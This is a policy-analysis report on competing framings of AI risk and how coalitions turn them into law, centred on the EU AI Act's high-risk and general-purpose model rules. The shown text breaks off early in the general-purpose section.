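# How competing framings of AI risk enter and harden in legislation

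## Framings, coalitions and how to judge whether a rule has lasted

Laws on artificial intelligence address different dangers. One may protect people from unfair decisions by software, and another may require a manufacturer to check a product before selling it. A third may address the risk that a very capable model helps someone commit mass murder, or that its operators lose control of it. The European Union adopted a general AI law, the AI Act, in 2024. Colorado, California and New York have passed laws with narrower aims, and members of the US Congress have introduced bills. Lawmakers in all of these places have also heard warnings that regulation is the main threat because it slows innovation or gives rival countries an advantage.

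Each of these arguments is a framing, a way of presenting an issue that defines the problem, what or who causes it, whom it harms and what to do about it. Political scientists have studied how framings affect audiences and, mostly separately, how groups turn shared beliefs into law over many years. Both bodies of research bear on which arguments about AI have become binding rules for companies and which of those rules are likely to last.

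### What a framing does

In *Framing*, Entman (1993) defines framing as picking out some aspects of a situation and making them stand out in a text, so that readers lean towards a particular view of it. He lists four things a frame can do: define a problem, identify its cause, pass moral judgement and suggest a remedy. American news about foreign affairs during the Cold War did all four. Journalists presented civil wars abroad as the problem, communist rebels as the cause, atheistic aggression as the moral offence and US support for the other side as the remedy. A text need not do all four, and many speeches about AI only define a problem.

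Entman's best-known evidence is an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. Seventy-two percent chose the cautious programme when it was described as saving 200 people, but only 22 percent chose it when the same outcome was described as 400 people dying.

Those numbers don't transfer directly to a legislature, because each subject saw only one description and nobody argued for the other. Entman also cautions that finding a frame in a text doesn't prove that it influenced the reader. The point about omission does apply to legislatures, since a frame directs attention away from whatever it leaves out, and remedies that nobody mentions gain few supporters. Entman cites the sociologist William Gamson's observation that a frame is strongest once a common term contains it,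 as with "affirmative action", because anyone who then uses different words risks sounding uninformed. Statutory definitions probably have this effect unusually strongly, because after a law defines "systemic risk", companies, regulators and judges have to argue in those words.

### Three framings of the risk, and one of regulation

The fundamental-rights framing treats threats to equality, privacy and due process as AI's main danger. It gained force from a run of scandals that began around 2016. ProPublica reported on COMPAS, a program that US courts used to predict reoffending. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the program labelled Black people high-risk at nearly twice the rate of white people. Amazon built a résumé screener that learned to penalise the word "women's". A fraud-detection algorithm at the Dutch tax authority wrongly flagged thousands of families as benefit cheats. Boine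 argues in *How Narratives Are Shaping AI Law and Policy* that such cases led policymakers to see AI as statistical software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a prison sentence.

The product-safety framing treats AI as a product whose maker must assess, reduce and document its risks before and after sale. It combines easily with the other framings because it defines a method more than a particular harm. Boine calls the AI Act fundamentally a product-safety regulation, while *The Bathtub of European AI Governance* (2026) describes it as based on fundamental rights and oriented to risk. Both descriptions can be true, since the first concerns how the law works and the second concerns the harms it is meant to address.

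The catastrophic-risk framing concerns the most capable models, which Americans usually call frontier models. Its advocates fear mass harm, either through misuse or through loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. Boine notes that they favour a comparison with nuclear weapons and draw their remedies from it: monitoring what models can do, requiring safety tests and perhaps restricting access to computing power. Rights advocates start from a different question. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) describes safety researchers as treating alignment as a problem of control and ethics researchers as treating it as a problem of justice, and some ethics researchers add that talk of catastrophe distracts from harms already happening.

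Boine traces the American version of the competitiveness framing to two matches of the board game Go. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol, and in May 2017 it beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie. Two months later China published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The investor Kai-Fu Lee called the defeats China's "Sputnik moment", magazine writers took up the idea of an AI cold war, and in 2021 a commission set up by Congress warned that America was unprepared. This story makes export controls look natural and cooperation on safety look naive. It can shape policy even though its account of causes is shaky. Canada had published a national AI strategy before China did, and by Boine's own telling the Chinese plan never mentioned the United States. In Europe the competitiveness framing is more often about reducing paperwork. Bertelsmann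 Stiftung's *"Simplifying" European AI Regulation* describes the European Commission's Omnibus agenda, a programme to cut bureaucracy and remove contradictions between existing laws, which now extends to digital rules.

| Framing | Problem | Who suffers | Who is responsible | Usual remedy | Main advocates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fundamental rights | Automated decisions discriminate, invade privacy or deny due process | Job applicants, defendants, benefit claimants, migrants | Developers, and the organisations that use a system to decide about people | Impact assessments, transparency, human oversight, bans on some uses | Digital-rights and civil-liberties groups, researchers on algorithmic accountability |
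| Product safety | A product reaches the market with risks its maker has not dealt with | Users and anyone else exposed to the product | The maker, and to a lesser degree sellers and users | Risk management, testing and documentation before sale, monitoring afterwards | Product regulators, standards bodies, consumer groups |
| Catastrophic risk | The most capable models could cause mass harm through misuse or loss of control | The public at large, possibly all of humanity | The few companies that train frontier models | Capability monitoring, safety tests, incident reports, limits on computing power | AI safety researchers and advocates, some people inside the frontier companies |
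| Competitiveness | Regulation slows innovation or helps rival countries | Domestic firms, the economy, national security | Legislators and regulators | Fewer, later or simpler rules; public investment in chips and research | Technology companies, trade associations, national-security strategists |

The last column is the most approximate. Civil society in particular does not fit in a single row. In *Between Fundamental Rights and Existential Risks*, Fenner (2026) shows civil society organisations competing with one another over what should count as a risk or a harm under the AI Act.

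The table also has no row for companion chatbots, which imitate friendship or romance. They do not decide about anyone's job or liberty, and they do not need a frontier model. Boine argues that neither of the two stories behind the AI Act, biased algorithms and ever more powerful models, covered them, although teenagers were using them heavily and at least one had died by suicide after a chatbot encouraged it. This is another example of Entman's point about omission.

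### The advocacy coalition framework

A framing needs people to promote it. In the 1980s, the political scientists Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith began developing a theory about such people. They doubted that the usual model of policymaking as a series of stages explained much. *The advocacy coalition framework*, by Weible and Nohrstedt, summarizes their theory.

The unit of study is the policy subsystem, which consists of the people and institutions that regularly try to shape policy on one issue in one jurisdiction. It includes officials and legislators, as well as lobbyists, scientists and journalists if they are trying to influence policy. Subsystems can overlap or sit inside one another. For example, AI policy in Colorado is a subsystem within US AI policy, and it overlaps with the state's civil-rights and consumer policy.

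People in a subsystem cannot weigh every piece of evidence, so they rely on beliefs, which the theory sorts into three levels. Deep core beliefs are general values, such as how far the state should restrain private business. Policy core beliefs are positions on the policy problem as a whole, such as whether a company that trains a frontier model should owe the public a legal duty to prevent catastrophe. Secondary beliefs concern the details, such as how much computing power should trigger the duty or how large the fine should be.

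An advocacy coalition consists of people and organisations that share policy core beliefs and coordinate to some degree, from drafting a bill together to adjusting their plans to suit one another. Researchers have usually found between one and five coalitions in a subsystem. Coalitions compete using resources such as legal authority, public opinion, information, supporters to mobilise, money and skilful leaders. In bitter conflicts, members tend to exaggerate their opponents' power and malice, which Sabatier and colleagues named the "devil shift".

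On this theory, a law translates the winners' beliefs, so it can be read at the same levels as those beliefs. A change to the law's policy core counts as major, and a change to its secondary aspects counts as minor.

Weible and Nohrstedt describe four routes to major change. A shock may come from outside the subsystem, as when an election replaces the government. A shock may also come from inside, such as a serious AI accident, in which case people are quicker to assign blame. Coalitions may learn, when experience or research permanently changes their beliefs. Or they may negotiate, most likely in a "hurting stalemate", where every side finds the present situation intolerable and has no other venue to try. No route is enough by itself, because a coalition still has to exploit the opening, and Weible and Nohrstedt concede that the theory explains little about how coalitions do this.

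Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith expected opponents to learn from each other mainly where conflict is moderate, where both sides meet in a forum with professional norms, and where accepted data and theory exist. Researchers can count how often a hiring tool rejects women, but there is no accepted figure for the probability that people lose control of a future model. If the theory is right, evidence alone should bring the two sides together more slowly on loss of control than on hiring bias.

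Two more of its hypotheses bear on whether AI laws last. One is that coalitions give up secondary beliefs before they admit any weakness in the policy core. Supporters of an AI law who come under pressure would therefore be expected to compromise on thresholds, dates and penalties before giving up the principle that someone owes a duty. The other is that a programme's policy core will survive as long as the coalition that created it stays in power, except where a higher jurisdiction imposes a change. In the United States, that exception usually takes the form of preemption, in which federal law displaces state law.

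The advocacy coalition framework has produced a very large literature, but its results are less impressive. Wesche, Dütschke and colleagues (2025) started their review, *Coalitions, coordination, and contestation*, from more than 700 articles. Researchers have recently applied the framework to new technologies, and *Global governance of emerging technologies and the advocacy coalition framework* (Lo, Onderco and Polito, 2026) introduces studies of cyber warfare, gene editing, 5G and military AI. Weible and Nohrstedt report mixed findings on whether coalitions stay stable, and cite a Danish study of pharmacy policy in which opponents changed one another's policy core beliefs, which the theory had not predicted. Dowding, in *The advocacy coalition framework*, is harsher, and judges that the framework mostly describes, that most of its hypotheses are relatively trivial and that few have empirical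 confirmation. It seems safest to use the framework as a source of questions and a few testable predictions.

### Why AI strains the theory

Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith had long conflicts in mind, and the standard advice is to follow a policy subsystem for ten years or more. AI policy does not yet have that long a history. The European Commission published the white paper that led to the AI Act in 2020, and ChatGPT, which changed what most legislators meant by AI, appeared in November 2022.

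Political scientists call a subsystem nascent while its coalitions are still forming. *Analyzing Beliefs and Coordination in Nascent Policy Subsystems* (Ingold, Wiedemann and colleagues, 2025) gives three signs of a nascent subsystem: the issue, or the way of looking at it, is new; there is little or no policy on it yet; and it is unclear which level of government should deal with it. The paper treats maturity as a matter of degree, not age. By those signs, the European subsystem is more mature than the American one. The EU has a law and a clear answer about who legislates, while the fight over preemption in the United States is about which level of government is in charge. *Agenda-setting in nascent policy subsystems* (Lemke, Trein and Varone, 2023), a study of German AI policy from 2017 to 2019, proposes that a subsystem is also maturing when people in different institutions begin to discuss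 the same issues and instruments.

In *A Three-Stage Model of the Maturation of Nascent Policy Subsystems*, Garic and Leifeld (2025) studied how coalitions first form, using Britain's response to COVID-19. They coded organisations' statements about possible measures in three national newspapers, with 523 statements from 113 organisations in March 2020 and 1,631 from 248 organisations in October and November. They then drew networks linking organisations that agreed more often than they disagreed.

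In March most of the government, the health bodies and the universities formed one large cluster that supported almost any plausible measure. Garic and Leifeld call this stage problem discovery. Groups with a narrow constituency, such as airlines, were at the edge of the cluster and already knew what they wanted to protect. By the autumn the debate had reached the second stage, differentiation, and the large cluster had split. Ministers favoured limited restrictions, many health experts thought them too lax, and a new group of religious organisations and Conservative politicians worried about civil liberties. In the last stage, consolidation, these fragments are expected to join with compatible partners, including interest groups, until there are two stable opposing coalitions.

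Garic and Leifeld did not observe that last stage. Their data end in November 2020, and they infer the rest from polarisation late in the period and later disputes over vaccines and bailouts. They also built the model from the only case that supports it, and a pandemic forces faster decisions than most other problems do. Still, the model suggests that in AI policy, early agreement that "something must be done" is weak evidence of lasting support, because nearly everyone endorses nearly everything in the discovery stage. The alliances that matter form later, when advocates of rights, product safety and catastrophe prevention find out whether they can accept one another's remedies and which of them can reach a deal with industry.

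Swiss evidence from Ingold and colleagues complicates the prediction that secondary beliefs give way before core ones. They surveyed organisations in three young policy subsystems, covering fracking in the canton of Neuchâtel and food waste and antibiotic resistance at the national level, and clustered them separately by policy core beliefs and by secondary beliefs. The two sets of clusters did not match. On fracking, six left-wing and green organisations stood apart in their core beliefs, but four different organisations, which opposed a ban, stood apart on the choice of instruments. On antibiotic resistance, the five organisations that coordinated most closely, including farming, meat and pharmacists' groups, had in common their opposition to particular market instruments. These are small surveys (22 organisations for fracking), and the line between core and secondary beliefs depends partly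 on who draws it. But if AI coalitions are similar, a bill's supporters may agree on an instrument such as incident reporting while disagreeing about why it is needed. A threshold or reporting rule could then hold an alliance together, rather than being the first thing its members would trade away.

An issue can also skip this formative stage if an established subsystem absorbs it. Ingold and colleagues expect the old coalitions to carry over in that case. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) studies a similar possibility, under the name "subsystem shopping", in US state legislatures.

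### Five tests of durability

None of this research provides a way to tell whether a framing has taken hold in law. The five questions below were written for this report to help judge that, and they are not an established test in the literature.

1. Is there binding text? A strategy, a speech or a voluntary code can express a framing without obliging anyone to do anything.
2. Does the text name who must act? A duty that falls on "stakeholders" falls on nobody.
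3. Does a regulator have powers to enforce the duty, for example to demand documents, order changes or impose fines?
4. Do the duties already apply? Legislatures often set a starting date years after the vote, and they can move it.
5. Has the rule survived an attempt to weaken it, whether by repeal, amendment, delay, lawsuit or preemption?

All three Swiss issues produced an official response, but the questions show how the responses differ. Neuchâtel responded to fracking with a moratorium, which is binding and makes clear who must refrain from drilling. Because a moratorium is temporary, its hardest test comes when it expires and politicians have to decide whether to renew it. The federal government adopted a strategy for antibiotic resistance and an action plan for food waste. Both list measures that authorities could take, and both fail the first question until somebody turns a measure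 into a legal duty.

The answers apply to individual provisions, since one act can contain several framings and a legislature can gut one chapter while leaving the next alone. A postponed rule fails the fourth question, but if the duty stays in the text, the framework's distinction between major and minor change suggests that the coalition behind it lost a secondary point and kept its core. Repeated postponement is harder to classify, because a duty that never takes effect is only a principle, and opponents may well prefer to delay a law they could not repeal.

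A young law may not have faced a serious attack yet, so an unanswered fifth question counts neither for nor against it. Some rules go unchallenged because they require so little that nobody has a reason to spend money fighting them, and such a rule can look more durable than a stricter one that lost a clause in a hard fight. A rule can also last without being effective. A company could file every report that a law requires, on time and to a regulator with full powers, and still train a model that it cannot control.

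## The EU AI Act's high-risk rules: fundamental rights inside product-safety law

The largest part of the EU AI Act covers systems it calls "high-risk". Many of them help decide whom to hire, who receives a welfare benefit or whether to grant asylum. The main fear about these systems is that they will violate people's rights, yet the Act's duties for their makers come from EU product-safety law, which is also used for lifts, toys and medical devices.

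### Why the Commission turned to product-safety law

The European Commission, the EU's executive, published a White Paper on AI in February 2020 and invited comments. The paper presented AI as both an economic opportunity for Europe and a source of risks that needed regulation. In April 2021 the Commission proposed the AI Act as a regulation, a type of EU law that binds companies directly. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, where national ministers sit, each settled on changes and then negotiated a common text with the Commission. Parliament and the Council adopted the Act in 2024, and it entered into force that August.

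The EU's limited powers heavily shaped the proposal. The EU can legislate only where its treaties allow it to, and they give it no general power to protect fundamental rights. Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows it to harmonise national rules to improve the internal market. The Commission based its proposal mainly on that article, supported by another on personal data. Ho-Dac (2023), in *Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that this double basis could explain why the proposal mixes market and rights aims. By contrast, the EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, rests on the personal-data article alone.

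Kaminski and Selbst (2026), in *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*, think it is a mistake to read the law purely as European caution. The Act's first article mentions the functioning of the internal market and the uptake of AI before health, safety and fundamental rights. Much of the rest removes obstacles to companies selling the same system in all 27 member states.

Article 114 didn't settle the matter by itself, since the EU has used it for many kinds of law. But product-safety law was a tried method. It goes back to the mid-1980s, when European lawmakers stopped trying to harmonise every detail of national product rules. They decided to write only "essential requirements" on safety, health and other public interests, and to leave the technical detail to standards. In 2008 they tightened the checks before and after sale and called the result the New Legislative Framework. It works roughly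 like this:

1. The legislature writes the essential requirements in general terms, for example that the data used to train a system must be sufficiently representative.
2. At the Commission's request, private European standards organisations turn those requirements into technical specifications, known as harmonised standards.
3. Before selling a product, its maker carries out a conformity assessment, a documented check that the product and the maker's own procedures meet the requirements. For some products an independent body has to do this. The maker then attaches the CE mark and may sell the product anywhere in the EU.
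4. National market surveillance authorities monitor products on sale. They can demand corrections or take a product off the market.

Companies don't have to follow harmonised standards, but most have a strong reason to, because the authorities presume that a company that follows one has met the requirements it covers. Ho-Dac reports considerable mistrust of this system. Private committees write the standards without democratic debate, and the EU's Official Journal doesn't publish their full text, even though the EU's Court of Justice has held that they are part of EU law. Kaminski and Selbst call the AI Act a "legal exoskeleton" because standards will determine most of what its general wording requires.

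Product-safety law appealed strongly to the Commission because it could rely on decades of practice, existing authorities and companies that already knew the procedure. The Commission could also hope to avoid the GDPR's enforcement problems.

Earlier EU product-safety laws protected health and safety. The AI Act added fundamental rights, an addition Ho-Dac calls unprecedented. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* points out that a CE mark could come to indicate that a product respects fundamental rights as well as being safe.

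### What the rights organisations won and lost

On 30 November 2021, 115 civil society organisations set out the changes they wanted. epicenter.works (2021), an Austrian digital-rights group that helped draft the statement, published a summary of the demands and the full list of signatories. The signatories ranged from Amnesty International to groups for disabled people, undocumented migrants and app-based drivers. The Future of Life Institute, better known for warning about extreme risks from advanced AI, also signed. Such a broad list fits the discovery stage in Garic and Leifeld's model.

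The signatories wanted to add outright bans, duties for organisations that use AI, and rights for people affected by it, without asking lawmakers to abandon the product-safety core. They also wanted standards bodies to stick to genuinely technical questions. The Commission's draft had given affected people almost no role. In a joint opinion of June 2021, the EU's data-protection authorities called the absence of these people from the text a "blind spot".

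Parliament took up many of these demands. When two of its committees approved a text, Access Now's *Big wins, but gaps remain* welcomed safeguards that the organisation and its coalition partners had campaigned for. Pop's *Protecting fundamental rights in the age of AI* judges that the version Parliament adopted in June 2023 arguably improved the safeguards significantly. The final negotiations removed some of these improvements. Palmiotto's *The AI Act Roller Coaster* traces how protection rose and fell as the text moved between the institutions, and criticises the final text for protecting criminal suspects, migrants and asylum seekers less well than other people.

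| Demand in 2021 | Final Act |
|---|---|
| Ban social scoring | Banned |
| Ban remote biometric identification (such as facial recognition) in public places, whoever uses it | Ban covers only real-time use for law enforcement, with exceptions for finding victims, imminent threats and suspects in serious crimes; most other uses are high-risk |
| Ban emotion recognition | Ban covers workplaces and education, except for medical or safety reasons; high-risk elsewhere |
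| Ban systems that predict crime | Ban covers predictions about individuals that rest solely on profiling or personality traits |
| Ban profiling and risk assessment of migrants | No general ban; certain uses are high-risk |
| Make every user of a high-risk system assess its impact on rights and publish the result | Duty for public bodies, private providers of public services, and users of AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance; they file a summary |
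| Give affected people a right to an explanation and a judicial remedy | Right to an explanation of some decisions and to complain to a market surveillance authority; no right under the Act to sue the provider or the authority |
| Restrict harmonised standards to technical aspects | Standards can cover all the main requirements, including risk management and human oversight |

The Commission's draft already banned a few uses of AI, including social scoring by public authorities and some police use of live facial recognition. The final list is longer, and it also bans scraping photographs from the internet to build facial-recognition databases. Kaminski and Selbst call this the "Clearview AI ban", after the American company that had done it, and argue that the list as a whole follows well-known news stories. The bans are in the main text of the Act, so changing them takes the full legislative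 procedure. But the Commission can add a new use to the high-risk list by itself, provided the use belongs to one of the eight existing areas and is at least as dangerous as those already listed.

The fundamental rights impact assessment was the coalition's other notable gain. Before using a high-risk system, organisations subject to this duty must describe whom the system is likely to affect, what harm those people could suffer, how people will oversee the system and what the organisation will do if things go wrong. Gauci, in *The European Union's AI Settlement*, compares this with the impact assessment in the GDPR, which requires an organisation to consult the regulator before it starts if the risk is still high after precautions. The AI Act doesn't require that consultation. An organisation can go ahead once it has completed its assessment and filed a summary, so Gauci, a practising lawyer,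 advises companies to treat the assessment as a record of decisions within their ordinary risk management.

The coalition itself judged the Act harshly. Aszódi (2024), in *EU's AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights*, wrote for AlgorithmWatch of many missed opportunities. EDRi's *Packed with loopholes* (2024), a guest article by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, listed flaws including weak impact assessments, companies' assessment of their own risks and a sweeping exemption for national security. It attributed them to industry lobbyists, police and security services having far more influence than rights groups, especially in the Council and the final negotiations. Campaigners were about to fight over guidelines and standards, so they had reason to stress what was missing, and their results would look better compared with the 2021 draft than with their demands. Still,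 the table supports their main complaint, with the gaps clustered around policing and migration.

### A hiring system under the Act

Suppose a software company sells a retail chain a program that reads CVs and ranks job applicants. The Act calls the software company the provider and the retail chain the deployer. The provider trained the program on records of past hires, most of them men. The right at stake is freedom from discrimination, which the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees.

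Recruitment is on the Act's high-risk list. A provider can opt out of the category if its system does only minor work, such as a narrow procedural task, and poses no significant risk. No authority checks that decision in advance, though the provider must document it and register the system. But the opt-out doesn't cover systems that profile people. Ranking applicants by their CVs almost certainly counts as profiling, so the provider of a system that does this would have to comply with the high-risk rules.

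Article 9 requires the company to set up a risk management system. It must identify and estimate the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, take measures against them, and test the program. Discrimination against women is an obvious risk to consider, since Amazon's résumé screener discriminated against them. Once the program is on sale, the company must keep collecting data on its performance and look for risks it missed earlier.

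Article 10 requires the data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. The data must also have suitable statistical properties for the people on whom the deployer will use the system. Of the Act's requirements, these come closest to addressing the cause of the problem, because a program that learns from a mostly male workforce can learn to prefer men. The company might add records from other employers or give the women's records more weight. But a representative dataset can still contain biased decisions if managers used to turn down good female applicants, and a more complete record of those decisions wouldn't remove the bias.

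Both firms have duties regarding human oversight. The provider must design the program so that people can oversee it, and its instructions must specify how much oversight the program needs and how well it performs for particular groups. The retail chain must follow those instructions and assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. Kaminski and Selbst quote an earlier analysis by Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius, who found it strange that the user's task amounts to following the manual. If the manual requires only that a manager glance at the shortlist, the Act itself adds little.

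Providers of hiring software may then carry out the conformity assessment themselves, under an internal procedure, as may providers of most other systems the Act regulates because of their effect on rights. AI in a product such as a medical device follows the rules for that product, which Kaminski and Selbst describe as requiring an outside assessor. Hiring software therefore generally gets no independent check for errors that could deny thousands of women an interview, although AI in a medical device is checked for errors that could injure a patient. *The European Union's AI Act*, a handbook chapter, argues more broadly that many of the Act's central provisions leave critical regulatory tasks to providers without adequate oversight.

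The retail chain, as a private employer, doesn't have to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment, but a city council that bought the same program would.

### When discrimination becomes an acceptable risk

The rights and product-safety framings conflict most sharply in Article 9's requirement that "residual" risk be acceptable. The provider must reduce the risk from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, until what remains is acceptable. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity.

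In a hypothetical example, the hiring program shortlists 30 percent of qualified men and 20 percent of equally qualified women in testing. The company adjusts the data and raises the women's rate to 27 percent, but its engineers report that any further correction would make the ranking noticeably less accurate. About 30 of every 1,000 qualified women who apply now miss a shortlist that they would have reached at the men's rate. The Act doesn't specify how large a gap is acceptable. The company makes the first judgement, records its reasons and, if it is satisfied, attaches the CE mark.

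The risk manager treats those 30 women as part of an estimate. A court hearing a discrimination claim would ask whether the employer had violated the right of the woman who brought it. Kaminski and Selbst stress that the question in EU rights law is normally whether a violation took place, while in product-safety law it is how much harm is tolerable.

The contrast is easy to overstate, because discrimination law also tolerates some unequal results. If an apparently neutral practice puts women at a disadvantage, an employer can defend it by showing that it pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means, so some of the 30 might lose in court. But the employer has to justify the practice to a judge, with the applicant present. Under Article 9, the provider, which has a product to sell, decides what is acceptable and records the decision in a technical file that applicants have no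 right to inspect.

Under the Act, the deployer must tell a rejected applicant that it used a high-risk system in a decision about her. She can ask for an explanation and complain to a market surveillance authority, but she has to rely on other law for compensation. The EU has since postponed the high-risk duties, so they have not yet required any provider to defend the gap it considers acceptable.

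### Can the two legal traditions work together?

Almada and Petit (2025), in *The EU AI Act*, argue that combining product safety with fundamental rights can fail if lawmakers overlook the structural differences between the two traditions. They organise the argument around three ideas from research on law and technology: the pacing problem, the regulatory lens and institutional path dependence. In a version posted in 2022, they presented the second idea as a mismatch between means and ends.

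Technology changes faster than law, which is known as the pacing problem. The AI Act's core assumes that one company builds a system for a particular purpose and another uses it for that purpose. This assumption suits a CV-ranking program but not ChatGPT, which appeared while the legislature was still working on the Act and led it to add separate rules for general-purpose models. Product law usually adapts through standards and lists that the Commission can update, while rights develop as courts decide new cases. It is not clear that either process is fast enough.

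The category in which a law places a technology, or its regulatory lens, affects which problems regulators notice. Kaminski and Selbst argue that by treating AI as a product, the EU directed attention away from AI's role in bureaucratic decisions. A hiring program might work exactly as its manual describes and still do harm because a hurried manager rejects everyone ranked below tenth. The Act's definition of risk has a similar effect. Engineers can estimate how often a lift cable will break and how badly people will be hurt, but there is no agreed way to score the severity of an unfair rejection, or of many small disadvantages that one person faces across several employers.

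Institutional path dependence is the tendency of organisations to keep doing what they were set up to do. In Finland, a 2024 draft law assigned supervision of the Act to ten existing market surveillance authorities, with the transport and communications agency as the point of contact. Italy's government proposed its cybersecurity agency, while Luxembourg and Malta chose data-protection authorities. Kaminski and Selbst expect these choices to produce quite different enforcement across countries, and many of the agencies have little experience of rights cases.

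The courts may not make up for it. Under the GDPR, people can complain to a regulator and sue either the regulator or the company, and national courts can refer difficult questions to the Court of Justice. The AI Act gives people no comparable right to sue, so fewer cases may reach the Court of Justice, though a court in Sofia has already asked it whether the Act's right to an explanation entitles a mobile-phone customer to know how an automated system calculated the bill.

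Defenders of the Act can reply that it was meant to protect rights in combination with other laws. Graef, a policy officer at the Commission, and Paul Nemitz make this case in *Addressing the Challenge of Protecting Fundamental Rights Through AI Regulation*. They see the EU's digital laws as complementary, with the Charter, equality law and the GDPR giving people rights and remedies, and the AI Act adding duties that apply before anyone is harmed.

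Those duties matter because victims can seek a remedy only if they know that something happened. A rejected applicant can't tell from her own rejection that the program shortlisted 30 percent of the men and 27 percent of the women. The provider can see this, and the Act requires it to check for such differences and keep a record. National bodies that protect fundamental rights can demand that record and ask a market surveillance authority to organise tests. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights (2025), one of these bodies, describes its work as part of a joint system of supervision and calls fundamental rights a common thread throughout the Act.

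Ho-Dac, a volunteer member of the French standards commission on AI, extends the reply to standards, arguing that engineers who build systems by following standards that omit rights would learn to ignore rights too. The 115 organisations wanted rights kept out of standards because they distrusted the standards committees. Keeping them out prevents industry experts from weakening them, but it also leaves small software companies with no practical guidance on what counts as discrimination.

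The reply is strong on prevention but weaker where it depends on other laws. In February 2025 the Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have harmonised some of the rules on claims for harm caused by AI. The rights bodies can ask for documents and tests, but Gauci notes that the Act creates no rights tribunal with the power to stop a system on rights grounds alone. Market surveillance authorities have power over products, but it is unclear how they will use it. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) lists as unanswered questions what part they will play in identifying violations of rights and how much weight an impact assessment will carry. If they treat a three-point gap between men and women as seriously as a faulty brake, much of Almada and Petit's worry goes away. Private hiring is a hard test because the provider assesses its own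 system and the employer does not have to carry out an assessment.

### Which arguments survived the drafting

*What Survives Legalisation?* (Lake, 2026), a master's thesis at Leiden University, tried to explain why some arguments become law and others drop out, using the replies to the 2020 White Paper. Lake kept 326 of 440 position papers, excluding those that were too short or not in English. A program searched each sentence for terms such as "fundamental rights", "competitiveness" or "certification", assigned the sentence to a theme and gave explicit demands more weight than descriptions. The totals showed which themes each author emphasised, and a clustering algorithm used them to sort the authors into six groups.

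The largest group of papers focused on technical governance, meaning standards, certification, transparency and risk assessment. It included papers from companies, universities, NGOs and public authorities. In the group focused on rights, about 44 percent of papers came from NGOs, but some 15 percent came from business organisations. Companies and business associations wrote roughly 70 percent of the papers in an industry group, which called for proportionate rules and legal certainty. The other three groups stressed innovation and competitiveness, medical and sectoral safety, or a mixture of themes. Lake concludes that the debate did not divide neatly into industry and civil society.

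Lake next measured how closely each group's profile resembled the White Paper and the final Act. Every group's profile resembled the Act less than the White Paper. The drop was smallest for the technical governance group, slightly larger for the mixed group, larger again for the rights group, and largest for the innovation and industry groups.

Lake's explanation is "institutional filtering". A White Paper can set out values and ambitions, but a regulation has to state who must do what and who will check, so arguments already in that form get through drafting more easily. For example, a duty on deployers to assign oversight to a trained person, which an inspector can check, is easier to enforce than a general requirement that AI respect human dignity. If this is right, the industry group's money and expertise couldn't save claims about competitiveness that were hard to write as obligations.

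The idea is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The program counted words, and "regulation" was one of the terms for its governance theme. The AI Act calls itself "this Regulation" throughout, so unless Lake's cleaning of the text removed those references, part of the shift towards governance is an artefact. The program also classed a footnote mentioning the Catalan Competition Authority as a deep core belief about markets, because it contained the word "competition". The thesis reports that about nine percent of sentences, on average, matched any rule, but one of its appendices implies that the typical figure is closer to half. Lake does acknowledge that six groups was a compromise, because the data had no single natural division, and that a correlation between papers and a law doesn't show influence.

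Counting words also misses what lobbyists keep out of a law. If a company persuades legislators to drop a requirement for outside assessment, the only trace may be a clause about internal control, which looks like governance language. So a fall in resemblance to the industry group's language doesn't show that industry lost.

The study also provides little evidence about the catastrophic-risk framing. The consultation took place in 2020, before general-purpose models mattered to most legislators, and loss of control was not among Lake's main themes. The filtering idea does suggest a difficulty for this framing, since "keep AI under human control" is closer to the broad appeals to dignity than to a duty.

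Grozdanovski and De Cooman give a rival account of how the Commission handled the consultation. In *Forget the Facts, Aim for the Rights*, they find that it disregarded the evidence it had gathered on several important points, including whether AI needed one general law or separate laws for each sector. Both kinds of law can contain precise duties, so the demands of legal drafting can't explain the choice between them.

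The 2021 statement is another test of Lake's idea. Some of its demands were vague, such as a "cohesive" approach to risk, but several of those that failed were easy to draft. A ban on the use of remote biometric identification in public places by anyone is simpler to write than the ban lawmakers adopted, which has three exceptions and requires prior authorisation. The GDPR already contained a model for a right to go to court. Those demands failed for some other reason, most likely opposition from police, security services and industry, which the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law blames. Writing the impact assessment as a duty may have helped it get into the Act, but lawmakers still exempted most private employers.

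## The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models: catastrophic risk as systemic risk

The Commission's 2021 bill had no specific rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and which other companies build into their products. Lawmakers wrote most of the Act's rules for these models in 2023. The strictest apply to models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risk specific to the most capable models. These are the closest thing in EU law to a rule against AI catastrophe, though the definition of systemic risk mentions neither catastrophe nor loss of control.

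### How the models got into the bill

The 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by purpose, so it had no place for a model with many uses. The Future of Life Institute was lobbying for rules on general-purpose systems before ChatGPT existed, and national ministers agreed a position that covered such systems in December 2022, about a week after OpenAI released the chatbot. ChatGPT soon had an estimated 100 million users. Its popularity still surprised EU legislators, as Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) recount in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*.

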